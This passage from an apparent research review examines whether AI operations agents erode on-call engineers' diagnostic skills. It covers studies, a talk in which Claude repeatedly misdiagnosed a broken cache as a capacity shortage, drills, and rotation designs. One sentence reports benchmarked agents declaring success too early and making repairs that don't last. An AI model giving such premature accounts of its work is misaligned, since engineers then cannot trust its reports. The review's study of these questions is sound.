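| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 endoscopists, 6 of them experienced | Finding polyps | Three phases in fixed order, no control group | Tested for fade and learning, found neither | Far, for the same reason |
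| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Quiz on a new library, including debugging | Randomized | Failure to learn | Moderate: software errors, but on paper and in small programs |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | 55 students | Recalling their own code | AI and no-AI groups, tested twice | Failure to learn | Moderate to far: memory of code, not diagnosis |
| Sankaranarayanan | AI users, with or without scaffolding | Maintaining software | Two ways of using AI | Probably failure to learn | Closest task: working on an existing system after losing the AI |
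| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 online participants | Fractions and reading | Randomized | Neither: lost practice and persistence within minutes | Far: short problems with known answers |

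## Reports from operations teams

No published study appears to have compared how well on-call engineers diagnose failures before and after an AI agent joined their team, or to have tested them without the agent afterwards. Companies have published a good deal about the agents, such as how often they find the right cause and whether incidents get shorter. Field evidence from other professions is also thin, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a July 2026 review.

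### Teams that adopted an agent

D'Antonio and Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, came closest to such a study. They followed an Amazon team of eight on-call engineers over 17 weeks and 232 tickets. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 read each new ticket, searched the team's runbooks and logs, and posted a diagnosis with recommended actions, typically within 36 seconds, but the engineers still made the decisions.

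D'Antonio and Xie report that the team resolved tickets faster, but their weekly figures offer little support for this. Alarm tickets stayed open for an average of 4.2 days in the first eight weeks and 4.7 days in the last nine. They give no figures from before the team began using the agent. A ticket can also stay open for days after an engineer has found the cause, and they regret not having measured the time to diagnosis, which the ticketing system didn't track.

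In one reported incident, the cause was a rogue internal library that nobody had documented. The agent found only a loosely related runbook, which didn't help. The on-call engineer solved the problem "via intuition" and then wrote a new runbook. The engineers on call had also developed the service, so this intuition may have come from writing code rather than from earlier incidents. If so, engineers who build what they operate might stay competent for longer, at least until agents write most of the code too.

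The other, more encouraging observation is that new team members learned procedures more quickly by watching the agent's step-by-step suggestions during live incidents. This somewhat eases the worry that new engineers will never learn the skills, but the report is anecdotal, and following a procedure is different from diagnosing a failure that no procedure covers.

Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, found a similar benefit for newcomers. They caused ten faults in a test system, and their agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and can only read data, named the right cause each time. Six on-call engineers at one company then read some of its reports. An engineer three months into the job learned enough from a report on an unfamiliar messaging system to understand the fault and choose a next step. A senior engineer said the agent added little when an alert was already familiar.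 The interviews suggested that the agent saves 20 to 30 minutes on the unfamiliar messaging faults and two to five on routine ones. But engineers would also have been learning how the unfamiliar system works during those 20 to 30 minutes.

The same study offers a little evidence on whether it takes operational experience to check an agent's work. Two raters scored each report on its diagnosis, evidence and recommended fixes. A practicing on-call engineer then settled their disagreements and lowered four of the 30 scores that both raters had set at the maximum. In one report, for example, the agent recommended looking up a missing software image in Amazon's registry, although the image came from a different one. The engineer may simply have been a stricter marker, but a reader without operational experience could easily miss this kind of mistake.

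Most other research measures only the agent. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 22 systems, of which 14 only advise, six investigate without changing anything, and two can act. Neither of those two has evidence from a controlled comparison in production. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the agent described in *KRCA* (2026) correctly identified the service and type of failure in 82% of 483 emergency incidents. Before the agent, finding the cause took about 52 minutes on average. Kuaishou could look for skill fade in the remaining 18%, about 87 incidents, by comparing how long engineers spent on them with how long they used to spend on similar ones.

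*Diviner* (2026) describes an agent for large-scale infrastructure that found the exact cause in 45% of investigations and gave useful direction in 60%. Engineers using such an agent must still finish or redo many diagnoses, so their skills should fade more slowly, if at all, than if the agent resolved most incidents.

### A broken cache that looked like a capacity shortage

At QCon London in March 2026, Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's Claude models available, described a mistake that Claude made repeatedly when he used it to diagnose Claude's own outages. The mistake relates to how a language model answers a prompt. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a key-value cache. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reusing the stored results instead of processing the prompt again.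 The cache breaks easily, and when a service loses it, the servers must redo prefill for many prompts at once, which takes computing power that nobody had set aside.

The graphs from these outages look much the same, with requests roughly doubling when errors appear and then both dropping together. (The transcript of the talk calls these "filter requests", probably a mishearing of "prefill requests".) Whenever Palcuie asked Claude what had happened, it said that request volume had increased and he needed more servers.

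The data fit both that diagnosis and a broken cache equally well. If twice as many users had arrived, requests would have doubled and the overloaded servers would have returned errors. A broken cache could also double prefill requests, without any new users. If the servers normally find stored results for half of all prompts, they run prefill only for the other half, but without the cache they have to run it for every prompt.

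To reject the capacity diagnosis, a responder had to know that the line on the graph showed work inside the service, not outside demand, and that losing the cache creates such work. An engineer who knows this can quickly check whether users are sending more prompts and whether the share served from the cache has collapsed, but someone who has never heard of the cache has no reason to make these checks. Timing is a weaker clue. In a real surge, requests would tend to rise for a while before errors appeared, because a service with spare capacity can absorb some growth.

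Adding servers would have left the cache broken. New servers take time to start and have empty caches of their own, and the responder might meanwhile miss a chance to salvage the old cache. A partial fix could be worse, because with enough extra servers to absorb the repeated work, the errors would stop, and the team would record a capacity shortage, pay for the servers and have the same outage again later.

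Palcuie had seen this outage too often to believe Claude's wrong explanation, but he expects a new colleague to accept it immediately. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes a similar difference between engineers, who become more effective as they build up a mental model of the system and its past failures, and current agents, which start each incident like a new hire. Teams can write corrections down for an agent, as Amazon's Kiro team does. Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times and found that a note in its instruction file worked for the cache, but not for the many other situations in which it mistook correlation for causation.

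He didn't say which model made the mistake, but it was probably from Claude Opus 4.5's generation or earlier, since he investigated errors affecting Opus 4.5 on December 31, 2025. Agents have improved since then, and a current one might recognize the broken cache. But *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of 20 realistic operations tasks from October, still found agents declaring success too early, making repairs that didn't last, and reasoning poorly about causes. Engineers need the same sort of knowledge to catch those mistakes as to catch the one about the cache.

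By Palcuie's account, Claude did better on that New Year's Eve than he would have alone. Claude traced the errors to requests with exactly 22 images, then noticed that about 200 accounts were sending them. Those accounts were among roughly 4,000 created in the same period with the same email template. Claude concluded this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug and not alerted the team that handles account abuse. On another occasion, a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and was not yet trained for on-call work used Claude to find the line of code behind a wave of crashes before Palcuie had read two pages of logs. A newcomer with an agent can therefore gather evidence faster than an expert, but can still misdiagnose the problem when the evidence has two explanations.

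### Warnings and their authors' interests

Palcuie also raised what he calls the learning problem, which he hasn't resolved. He asks what an engineer has learned if Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback, and the engineer approves it and it works. He used to have junior engineers write postmortems to learn how the system's parts fit together, but Claude now writes the first draft. He also worries that engineers, who fix the faults behind their pages partly to avoid being paged again, may lose that motive if an agent handles the next page. His employer sells the model, so his doubts are more persuasive than his praise.

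Kalache predicts that average resolution times will fall while complex incidents take much longer. He recommends simulations as part of the answer, and his employer, the incident-management company Rootly, has partnered with Uptime Labs to offer them. Brent Chapman, who runs Great Circle, thinks skills will fade faster than they did in aviation, within months rather than decades, because AI is taking over more kinds of work at once. He also recommends exercises, and he sells consulting on incident management and is writing a book about it.

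A third warning comes from Elizabeth, in *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from SigNoz, which sells monitoring software. She asks whether engineers will get worse at the 5% of incidents that matter if AI handles the other 95%. She argues that people don't notice their skills fading, although she says she can feel it happening to her. She overstates the case when she writes that the US aviation regulator now mandates more manual flying. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that the regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to include manual flying in operations and training, and that a 2016 audit found the regulator poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand.

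None of these three writers describes a real outage that engineers handled badly because an agent had taken over their routine incidents. They argue mainly from Bainbridge's work and from other professions. They may still be right, and companies that sell agents have at least as much reason to play the problem down.

Few teams seem to be making up for lost practice. APMdigest reports that in a 2026 survey of SREs by Catchpoint, another monitoring vendor, only 6% of respondents had protected time for learning, and most spent three to four hours a month on new skills of any kind. Gan and Gan argue that a company may neglect practice even if it foresees the consequences. While a good automated checker is working, extra human skill prevents few additional errors, so paying for it looks like a poor investment. In their simulation, the organization with the best checker kept no routine practice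 and caught only 21.5% of errors when the checker first failed, while one with a weaker checker caught 75%. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from observing any company.

### Engineers who disagree

Malik sees agents as a way to preserve knowledge. Writing playbooks for them records what only senior engineers used to know, so a team loses less when those engineers leave. A playbook entry about the broken cache would have helped Palcuie's new colleague, but a playbook would not have helped with the undocumented library at Amazon, because an engineer had to find the cause before anyone could write it down.

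Malik also reports that agents gave his engineers more time to work on novel failures and improve the system. Palcuie hopes for the same, because he thinks preventing whole classes of incidents is worth more than fixing them one at a time. Papapanagiotou and colleagues, who object to preserving manual skills artificially, also expect agents to free engineers for novel problems. An engineer who spends the saved time studying how a service could fail might understand it better than one who restarts the same job every night. Any such benefit depends on how companies use the time, and a company could instead assign its engineers more features to build.

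Fewer pages also mean more sleep. Palcuie calls on-call work a tax on people that exists because their systems can't run unattended. An engineer on her second page of the night is probably worse at diagnosis than one who has slept, even if she learned something from the first.

### Google's cluster setups

Google ran into a related problem long before AI agents, when it automated the cluster setups on which its new hires had trained. In the mid-2000s, some services had more than a hundred components, and a cluster took six weeks or more to go from a working network to live traffic. Then senior management announced that five clusters would be ready on the same day and asked for all of them to be running within a week.

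Engineers already had tests that found configuration errors, and they paired each test with a script that fixed the error. To speed things up further, many teams that owned services handed the work to a single setup team and told it which scripts to run. At first this was fast and accurate.

Setups didn't stay fast and accurate, because the services kept changing. The people running the scripts were no longer experts in the services, so the scripts missed new steps and failed on new settings. The services' owners could have fixed the scripts, but they no longer suffered when the scripts broke and had little reason to make their services easy to set up. Google noted that the falling quality took a while to affect speed, but eventually setups were slow and inaccurate again.

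The story shows what can happen when one group runs automation that only another group understands. It isn't evidence of skill fade, since the setup team had never been experts in those services. Google addressed the problem by making each service's owners responsible for its setup automation, without bringing back manual setups, and the new arrangement kept working as the number of services grew. Similarly, a team with an operations agent could have the engineers who know a service maintain its playbooks and correct the agent's mistakes. An agent can read current code and documents, so it may not go out of date as quickly as Google's scripts did, but someone still has to notice when it does.

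### What average repair times hide

Google's setups slowed down only after a delay, so speed is a poor early warning of skill fade. Google's recent results with AI also measure speed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that, in an A/B test at Google, giving engineers an AI hypothesis about the cause of an incident cut mean time to mitigate by 10%. Dashboards that assemble the relevant evidence for each incident cut it by about 44%, but only for the incidents they support.

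These gains are useful, but they measure engineers and AI working together, so results can keep improving if engineers lose some skill while the AI gets better. A long-running A/B test could help detect this, because engineers handle some of its incidents without the AI's hypothesis. If those incidents took longer each year, engineers might be losing skill, or the incidents might be getting harder. The gap between incidents with and without the hypothesis would be misleading on its own, because the AI would appear more valuable as the engineers got worse.

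An average across all incidents is even less informative. Suppose a team has 95 routine incidents and five novel failures in a year, and then introduces an agent:

| | 95 routine incidents | 5 novel failures | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 40 minutes each | 240 minutes each | 50 minutes |
| With the agent | 10 minutes each | 360 minutes each | 27.5 minutes |

The average duration falls by 45%, even though novel failures last 50% longer. With routine incidents lasting 10 minutes, each novel failure would have to last 810 minutes (13.5 hours) for the average to return to its original level.

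Counting only the incidents that people handle can instead make engineers seem to have lost skill when they haven't. If the agent resolved all 95 routine incidents, the engineers' average resolution time would rise from 50 minutes to 240 even if they were as good as ever.

Reporting novel failures separately avoids both problems but leaves very few incidents to judge by. One outage of 840 minutes and four of 240 also average 360, so a single long outage could produce the whole increase in the table. The failures could also have become harder for reasons unrelated to the engineers, such as faster changes to the software.

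### What a team should record instead

A team should at least record whether the agent or an engineer correctly identified the cause, when they did, and, separately, when the effects stopped. It should use a fixed rule to decide whether a failure is novel, such as whether any playbook or past incident matched it. Otherwise people may call an incident novel because it took a long time. With so few novel failures, the team will learn more from listing each one than from averaging them.

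Even with good incident records, a team can't tell whether an engineer was less skilled or the incident was harder. To find out, it has to have engineers diagnose comparable faults without the agent, ideally once before the agent is introduced and then at regular intervals. Gan and Gan recommend using new cases each time, so that people can't rely on memory, and planting known errors where real ones are too rare. They also want organizations to record how much practice each person gets. For on-call engineers, this could be the date when each of them last diagnosed an incident unaided. Teams need to compare newcomers' scores with those of earlier newcomers.

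A separate test of how engineers judge the agent's proposals should count wrongly rejected ones as well as wrongly approved ones, because an engineer who rejected everything would never approve a bad fix. Gan and Gan use a standard measure from signal detection theory that combines the two:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of incorrect proposals the engineer rejects, F is the share of correct proposals she rejects, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. An engineer who rejects 80% of incorrect proposals and 10% of correct ones scores about 2.1. A colleague who rejects 95% of incorrect proposals and 45% of correct ones lets fewer errors through but scores about 1.8, because he is worse at telling good proposals from bad.

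Such tests need to be fairly large. Gan and Gan estimate that 100 incorrect and 100 correct cases would give a standard error of about 0.25, too imprecise to tell those two engineers apart reliably. A team of eight could judge 200 cases if each engineer took 25, but the result would describe the team rather than any one person. Small changes would be detectable only over long periods or across many teams.

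A company with many teams could go further and introduce the agent to them at different times, as Gan and Gan propose. Teams still waiting for it would show how much diagnostic skill changes for other reasons, such as staff turnover or a more complicated service. The company has to make this comparison during the rollout, while some teams still don't have the agent.

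## Evidence on drills: game days, role-played incidents and simulators

When an agent handles most routine incidents, engineers can still practice on failures that a colleague has prepared. Some software companies ran such exercises long before they had AI agents, to train newcomers and find weak points in their systems. One example is the game day, in which a team responds to a simulated or deliberate failure. Keeping experienced engineers in practice at diagnosis is a somewhat different purpose, and it matters which skills each kind of drill trains.

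### How the drills run

The simplest drill to set up needs only a meeting room. Google engineers call it the Wheel of Misfortune, and Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* likens it to a tabletop role-playing game. A game master picks two engineers to be on call and announces a page. The engineers say what they would check or do, and the game master tells them what they would see, such as the shape of a graph. If they call another team, the game master plays that team. They have 30 to 60 minutes to find the cause while their colleagues watch.

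The scenario in a role-played incident may be an old outage that newer engineers missed and others have forgotten, or an invented failure in a feature about to launch, for which everyone is equally unprepared. Petoff, van Winkel and colleagues (2019) write in *Training Site Reliability Engineers* that regular sessions sharpen troubleshooting, which Google teaches as forming hypotheses and ruling them out. But the engineers don't have to find the right graph among hundreds, because the game master describes it to them. The game master may also steer them away from false leads, which nobody does in a real outage.

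In a more realistic drill, the team takes one copy of its service out of live traffic and sends it artificial requests. A senior engineer then introduces a fault, such as a memory leak or a wrong setting, and trainees find and repair it with their normal tools.

Google's search team runs a version of this every quarter under the name "Let's burn a search cluster to the ground!" Before the engineers gradually damage the system, each of them predicts how it will react and explains why. An engineer whose knowledge of the system is outdated will probably predict wrongly and learn during the drill what has changed. The team also finds new bugs this way, because the system doesn't always fail as gracefully as they expect.

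Google runs larger exercises called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing). *Large Scale Incident Management at Google* (Ward, 2023) describes DiRT, which began in 2006, as a coordinated set of real and fictitious outages across the company. Some exercises remove people with relevant knowledge or experience so that the others have to manage without them. A team that relies on an operations agent could remove the agent in the same way.

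Companies can also buy simulated outages. Kalache describes one that Rootly offers with Uptime Labs, in which an engineer acts as incident commander while an online shop is failing. The engineer investigates with monitoring tools and uses a chat program to deal with colleagues, including a chief executive and customer support staff, all played by language models.

| Drill | What engineers work with | Skills it exercises most | Skills it exercises least |
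|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of Misfortune | A game master's answers | Choosing hypotheses and checks | Finding evidence in real data |
| Breaking a copy of the service | Their own tools and a real fault | Diagnosis and knowledge of the service | Dealing with customers and managers |
| DiRT | Real or fictitious outages across teams | Coordination, and coping without key people | Varies with the exercise |
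| Uptime Labs and Rootly | An invented shop and AI-played colleagues | Investigation and running the response | Knowledge of their own service |

### What refresher training preserves

Some of the best evidence that practice preserves skill comes from simulated process plants. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) reports three experiments in which engineering students learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant and did it again in week three. Some had a refresher of about half an hour in week two. Each experiment had 80 students and a different start-up procedure. The table shows the mistakes in week three as a share of all possible mistakes.

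| Refresher in week two | Fixed steps | Steps that depend on readings | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice: four start-ups with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test: one start-up that had to succeed | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises about the start-up | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Students who practiced made about half as many mistakes as students who had no refresher. The other two refreshers helped less, and made little difference on the task where the next steps depended on readings, which was the closest of the three tasks to diagnosis.

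The practice group started the plant four times in week two and the test group once, so the extra repetition may explain its better result. If so, a team might learn more from practising four small faults in an hour than from practising one elaborate outage.

Without a refresher, students lost much of their skill in two weeks. In the first experiment, they produced an average of 337 liters of purified gas in their best attempt in week one, but only 83 liters in their first attempt in week three. The practice group's average fell from 329 to 207 liters. Comparing a best attempt with a first attempt exaggerates the loss, but equally for both groups.

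*Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) reports two earlier experiments, with 68 people each, on the same kind of task. People who operated the plant again retained the skill, while those who did written exercises or took a knowledge test remembered the procedure but lost some of their ability to carry it out. By analogy, the Wheel of Misfortune may preserve what engineers know about failures better than it preserves their ability to find one in live data. It probably still preserves more than a written exercise would, because it makes engineers decide what to do next.

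The students were beginners with about two hours of training, and they were relearning a set procedure. Experienced engineers should forget more slowly, and diagnosis has no set procedure. *What should I do now?* reports on a group closer to on-call engineers, 24 trainee chemical technicians who refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality. They made fewer errors and responded faster, although some of that improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times.

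How often people need such practice depends on how fast they forget. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed they gained after about 13 months. If accuracy declines steadily, people who drill every three months would lose a little under a quarter of the accuracy gain between sessions, and those who drill every six months would lose nearly half. The meta-analysis covers skills that involve movement, so the figures are only a rough guide for diagnosis. If diagnosis follows the same pattern, engineers would start making more mistakes before they became noticeably slower, and a drill that measured only time would miss the early decline.

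### Practiced faults and new ones

Bainbridge warned that trainers can't simulate unknown faults, and those are the ones agents are most likely to leave to people. Bird (2026), in *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?*, adds that real incidents don't repeat exactly and that every agent upgrade changes the possible failures. Bird writes for PagerDuty, which sells its own agent. A team could get very good at handling past outages without being better prepared for new ones.

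Experiments on a simulated spacecraft life-support system suggest that this depends partly on how people train. In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) gave two groups about six hours of training on the same faults. One group learned to follow procedures. The other learned how the parts of the system affect each other, and the instructor kept asking them to predict symptoms and explain them afterwards. Of the 25 people trained, 17 returned after eight months without practice.

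The procedure group now took 131 seconds on average to identify a fault, up from 92. The other group took 113 seconds, up from 109. Neither group's accuracy fell significantly. These results are encouraging for diagnosis after a long break, but everyone could consult a fault-finding guide, and the system had not changed. After eight months away from a software service, an engineer would probably have to relearn parts of it. The groups were also small, with ten and seven people.

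Training in how the system works did not give people a clear advantage on new faults. Across both groups and both sessions, people misdiagnosed 22.5% of new faults and 8.8% of practiced ones on their first attempt.

Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues, in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance* (2010), found a trade-off between handling familiar faults and handling new ones. One group of students practiced each of five faults five times, following written steps. Another group had fewer repetitions and alternated between stabilizing the system and finding the fault. The instructor also froze the simulation from time to time to ask this group what was happening and what they needed to do. Over the next six weeks, the first group did relatively better on familiar faults, and the second group did relatively better on new ones.

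The evidence for this is weak. The two groups had only 13 and 14 students, and the result for accuracy was significant only at the 10% level, although the result for speed met the usual 5%. The questions were supposed to help by improving the students' awareness of the situation, but they did not improve measured awareness. Still, stopping a drill to ask an engineer what will happen next takes a game master almost no effort.

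General mental ability also matters. In *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer* (2017), Frank and Kluge gave 33 students a plant task that their training two weeks earlier had not covered. Students with higher ability did better, while a good memory made no measurable difference. A sample of 33 could easily miss a modest effect of memory, but the result fits the idea that recalling drilled steps is of limited use when the problem is new.

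Google tries to avoid teaching only known failures, and it advises against training engineers strictly through procedures and playbooks. In one of its classes, students imagine that everyone who runs Google News has disappeared on a cruise in the Bermuda Triangle. They have to work out how the service operates by tracing a request through it, and partway through they learn that they missed another route by which requests arrive. Each student then diagrams a service that they will be on call for and presents it to a senior engineer, who may discover that the service has changed. Students practice the general skill of understanding an unfamiliar system, which an engineer would need for almost any novel failure.

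### What pilots' simulator checks achieve

Kalache reports that US rules require airline captains to complete recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, with scenarios that include an engine failure during takeoff. Modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once per 100,000 engine hours. A pilot who flies 18,000 hours in twin-engine jets therefore has at most about a 30% chance of ever experiencing a shutdown, so the simulator is often the only place to practice handling one.

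The US regulator has done less about everyday manual flying. It encouraged the practice but, as Gan and Gan noted, was poorly placed to track it, so nobody can say how much the advice changed what pilots do or whether it improved their skills.

The effect of the simulator checks is also hard to measure, because every captain has to take them and there is no comparison group. Studies of pilots do show some of the checks' limits. All of Ebbatson's pilots had just passed a proficiency check, yet examiners rated 22% of them as weak in a harder exercise. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots whose recurrent training covered puzzling instrument readings handled them no better than the others. A pass therefore shows that a pilot can handle the maneuvers in the check, but it is weaker evidence that the pilot can handle other failures.

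Kalache uses the crash of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 to argue for simulator practice. Shortly after takeoff, the propeller on one engine stopped producing thrust. The aircraft could still fly on the other engine, but the crew misidentified the problem, and the plane crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The accident also shows that people can misdiagnose a type of failure that the industry knows well and trains for, so a software team shouldn't assume that one drill on a type of outage has prepared its engineers for it.

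Aviation's most useful lesson for on-call teams may be that organizations should set aside time for practice. A rule requires airlines to do this, but few of the SREs in Catchpoint's survey had time set aside for it.

### A drill for a team with an operations agent

Great Circle suggests a simple exercise in which the AI tools are down and engineers have to investigate a production problem by hand. It recommends judging whether they understand the system, not only whether they follow the process. The drill below starts that way and then adds a wrong proposal from the agent. It takes an hour and needs a game master, an engineer to respond and an observer to take notes.

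Suppose the team runs the checkout of an online shop. At 14:00, a configuration change cuts the time the checkout waits for its database from 2 seconds to 0.2 seconds. Many normal queries take longer than that, so the checkout abandons and resends them. The repeated queries overload a healthy database. The agent will identify the database as the cause and propose switching to the standby copy, which would then receive the same flood of queries.

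1. **Prepare the fault.** The game master creates the fault on a copy of the service with artificial customers and writes the agent's proposal, using real evidence such as the graph of slow queries. Another engineer tries the drill first to make sure that the data can settle the question.
2. **Start without the agent.** The game master tells the engineer that the agent is unavailable, and that a proposal will arrive later and may be right or wrong. Then the alert goes off.
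3. **Limit the damage.** The engineer chooses a mitigation, such as turning some customers away for a few minutes. The game master accepts any reasonable choice and lets the investigation continue.
4. **Stop and predict.** After about 10 minutes, the game master pauses the drill and asks what is happening and what will happen next.
5. **Commit to a diagnosis.** By minute 20, the engineer writes down the most likely cause, a level of confidence and one observation that would change it.
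6. **Compare it with the proposal.** The agent's proposal arrives. The engineer works out what each explanation predicts and looks for a check on which they disagree. If the database failed first, queries should have slowed down before the repeats began. In fact, the repeats rose at 14:00 and the queries slowed down three minutes later.
7. **Repair and confirm.** The engineer restores the old setting and checks that the repeats stop and the database recovers.
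8. **Discuss the result.** The team spends the last 15 minutes going through the observer's notes and explaining why the wrong proposal looked convincing.

The observer's notes might look like this:

| Measure | What the observer records | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses considered | Each one, and when the true cause first came up | Bad release, failing database, repeated queries (minute 16) |
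| Checks made | How many, and how many could separate the hypotheses | Nine, of which three could |
| Time taken | Until mitigation, written diagnosis and confirmed cause | 6, 19 and 31 minutes |

A high count isn't good in itself, since an engineer could name ten causes and test none. The notes are most useful for deciding what someone should practice next. If an engineer never thought of repeated queries because they didn't know the checkout sends them, a briefing on the service would help. If they knew but didn't think to check, more practice at diagnosis makes sense. An engineer who wrote down the right cause at minute 19 but then accepted the agent's explanation instead needs practice at weighing proposals.

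The wrong proposal is meant to teach engineers how an agent can go wrong, which Bird also recommends. It doesn't test vigilance, because engineers in the drill know that the proposal may be wrong. Spotting the error there doesn't show that they would spot it at three in the morning after eight correct proposals. The agent should be right in some sessions, because engineers who saw only wrong proposals would learn to reject all of them.

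### Whether drills help in real incidents

People in a drill have no customers to worry about. They also know that something will go wrong, as the copilots of Air France 447 did when they practiced stalls.

Stress may also change which parts of the job people neglect. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, put some of 76 engineering students through a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. All the students then started up the simulated wastewater plant, which they had learned to do two weeks earlier. The stressed students produced as much gas as the others but were worse at a secondary task, checking the level of a tank. A calm drill could therefore fairly show how well engineers handle the main fault but make them look better at noticing a second one than they would be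 under stress. A game master can partly correct for this by having the engineer post regular updates and watch another service during the drill.

Engineers may also learn things about a simulated service that aren't true of their own. Bird says the industry has nothing as good as a flight simulator, and proposes building rehearsals from a company's own past incidents. An invented service can give engineers practice at forming and testing hypotheses, but it can't update what they know about the service they run. A copy of their own service can do both, although it may not reproduce failures that appear only with real traffic at full scale.

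Even the companies that run drills don't regard them as equal to real incidents. Google acknowledges in its training chapter that tackling real outages will "always be more beneficial" for learning than tackling hypothetical ones. Ward says one reason for DiRT is to build "muscle memory" that shortens real incidents, but the briefing gives no figures to support this.

Google has clearer evidence that DiRT improves its systems. According to O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)*, some tests that Google once considered too risky are now routine and automated, because engineers fixed the weaknesses that made them risky. These fixes make the effect of drills on people harder to see. If incidents get shorter after several years of drills, the engineers may have become better at diagnosis, or the systems may fail less badly.

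The same gap exists in other fields. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues write that little is known about which refreshers work in highly automated, high-risk industries. Hayes, in *Use it or lose it?*, a paper on Australian emergency services, found limited research on how well their incident management teams retain skills. Senior members of those teams typically keep their accreditation for three to five years, subject to some exercises and refresher training.

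A large software company could test drills on its own engineers by randomly assigning half of the volunteers to a monthly drill for six months, then having everyone diagnose the same unfamiliar fault without an agent. If the drilled engineers did better, the practice would have carried over to a fault they had never seen. The company would still have to follow both groups through real incidents to see whether the drills helped there too, which could take years because each engineer sees so few novel failures.

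## Rotations that reserve real incidents for people, and the case against them

A team that doubts whether drills prepare its engineers for real outages could have them resolve some real incidents. Google's 2016 handbook, written long before operations agents existed, warns of "operational underload", in which a service is so quiet, or an engineer is on call so rarely, that the engineer loses touch with production. Google expected underload to make engineers either overconfident or underconfident. An overconfident engineer might approve an agent's bad proposal because the problem looks familiar, and an underconfident engineer might approve it because she doesn't trust her own doubts.

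Google's remedy was to size each team so that every engineer is on call at least once or twice a quarter.

### When a shift contains no diagnosis

The handbook also sets a minimum team size. Engineers should spend at most 25% of their time on call, so a team that always has two people on call needs at least 2 / 0.25 = 8 engineers. The underload rule implies a maximum size. A quarter has 13 week-long shifts with two places each, so a team can have up to 26 engineers if each is on call once a quarter, or 13 if each is on call twice.

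This rule counts shifts, so it keeps engineers in practice only if those shifts contain incidents. In the earlier example of a team with 24 incidents a month, the first responder would see about 5.5 a week without an agent and would almost never have a week with none. If an agent resolves 90% of the incidents, the average falls to 0.55 a week, and the engineer has nothing to diagnose in about 57% of weeks, assuming that incidents arrive at random. An engineer who is first responder for one week a quarter would satisfy Google's rule but probably diagnose nothing that quarter.

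Shrinking the rotation wouldn't solve this. With 2.4 escalated incidents a month, only two or three engineers could each handle one a month, and a group that small can't cover nights and weekends for long. One rotation could instead cover several services, but its engineers would know each service less well.

Google published a rewritten edition of the handbook in October 2026. *SRE book second edition* (Beyer and Huska, 2026) lists AI among the changes that prompted the rewrite. *Google revises Site Reliability Engineering book for AI era* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the new edition puts renewed emphasis on the human side of operations and describes how continuous automated checks now supplement scheduled game days. Such checks can find weaknesses in a service without giving any engineer practice at diagnosis. O'Reilly's preview of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones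 and colleagues, 2026) concerns outages in which no single component fails. These are likely to be hard for both agents and people. None of these descriptions mentions a new rule on underload, and Google's web page about being on call advertises the new edition but still sends readers to the 2016 chapter.

### What companies do and what researchers propose

Companies that use agents mostly let the agent investigate first. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes a 10 p.m. message that roughly 44 tests weren't running. He would once have spent about an hour investigating and fixing this. Now he asks Claude, which in this case found that the tests had disappeared that morning when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch for new behavior).

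Most of the arrangements that would give engineers more practice are only proposals. The simplest is a shift with the agent off. Great Circle recommends something similar, manual deployments during low-risk periods. It also recommends that companies treat AI tools as "useful but not required", so that losing them is only an inconvenience. An agent-free shift would show whether a team has achieved that. But the team can't choose which incidents arrive during the shift, and even serious ones would take longer to resolve.

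A team could instead send selected incidents to people and leave the agent on for the rest. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest that a system for assigning work should "perhaps occasionally" give people tasks it would otherwise give to an AI, to maintain their skills. They work at Google DeepMind, so Google has published both this proposal and an argument against preserving manual skills. In Google's A/B test of AI hypotheses, engineers also handle some incidents without that help, but the test's purpose is to measure the tool.

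The third arrangement leaves the agent on for every incident but hides its diagnosis until the engineer has written their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi proposed this order to prevent anchoring. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that experts also write a detailed rationale for their judgments, or a list of ways the plan might fail. The engineer's rationale has to come before they read the agent's, because otherwise they may only paraphrase it. The requirement doesn't help with incidents that the agent fixes without asking anyone.

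For newcomers, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system track each person's progress and assign tasks slightly beyond their ability. The agent would provide templates and do part of the work, then help less as the newcomer improved. On an on-call team, a new engineer might first choose between two explanations the agent has prepared, then suggest explanations for evidence it has gathered, and finally investigate alone. The researchers prefer this to having people shadow an agent, although the Amazon team reported that newcomers learned procedures by watching one.

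| Arrangement | Proposed or in use | What engineers practice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-free shifts | Great Circle proposes similar hands-on work | The whole response | Serious incidents also take longer |
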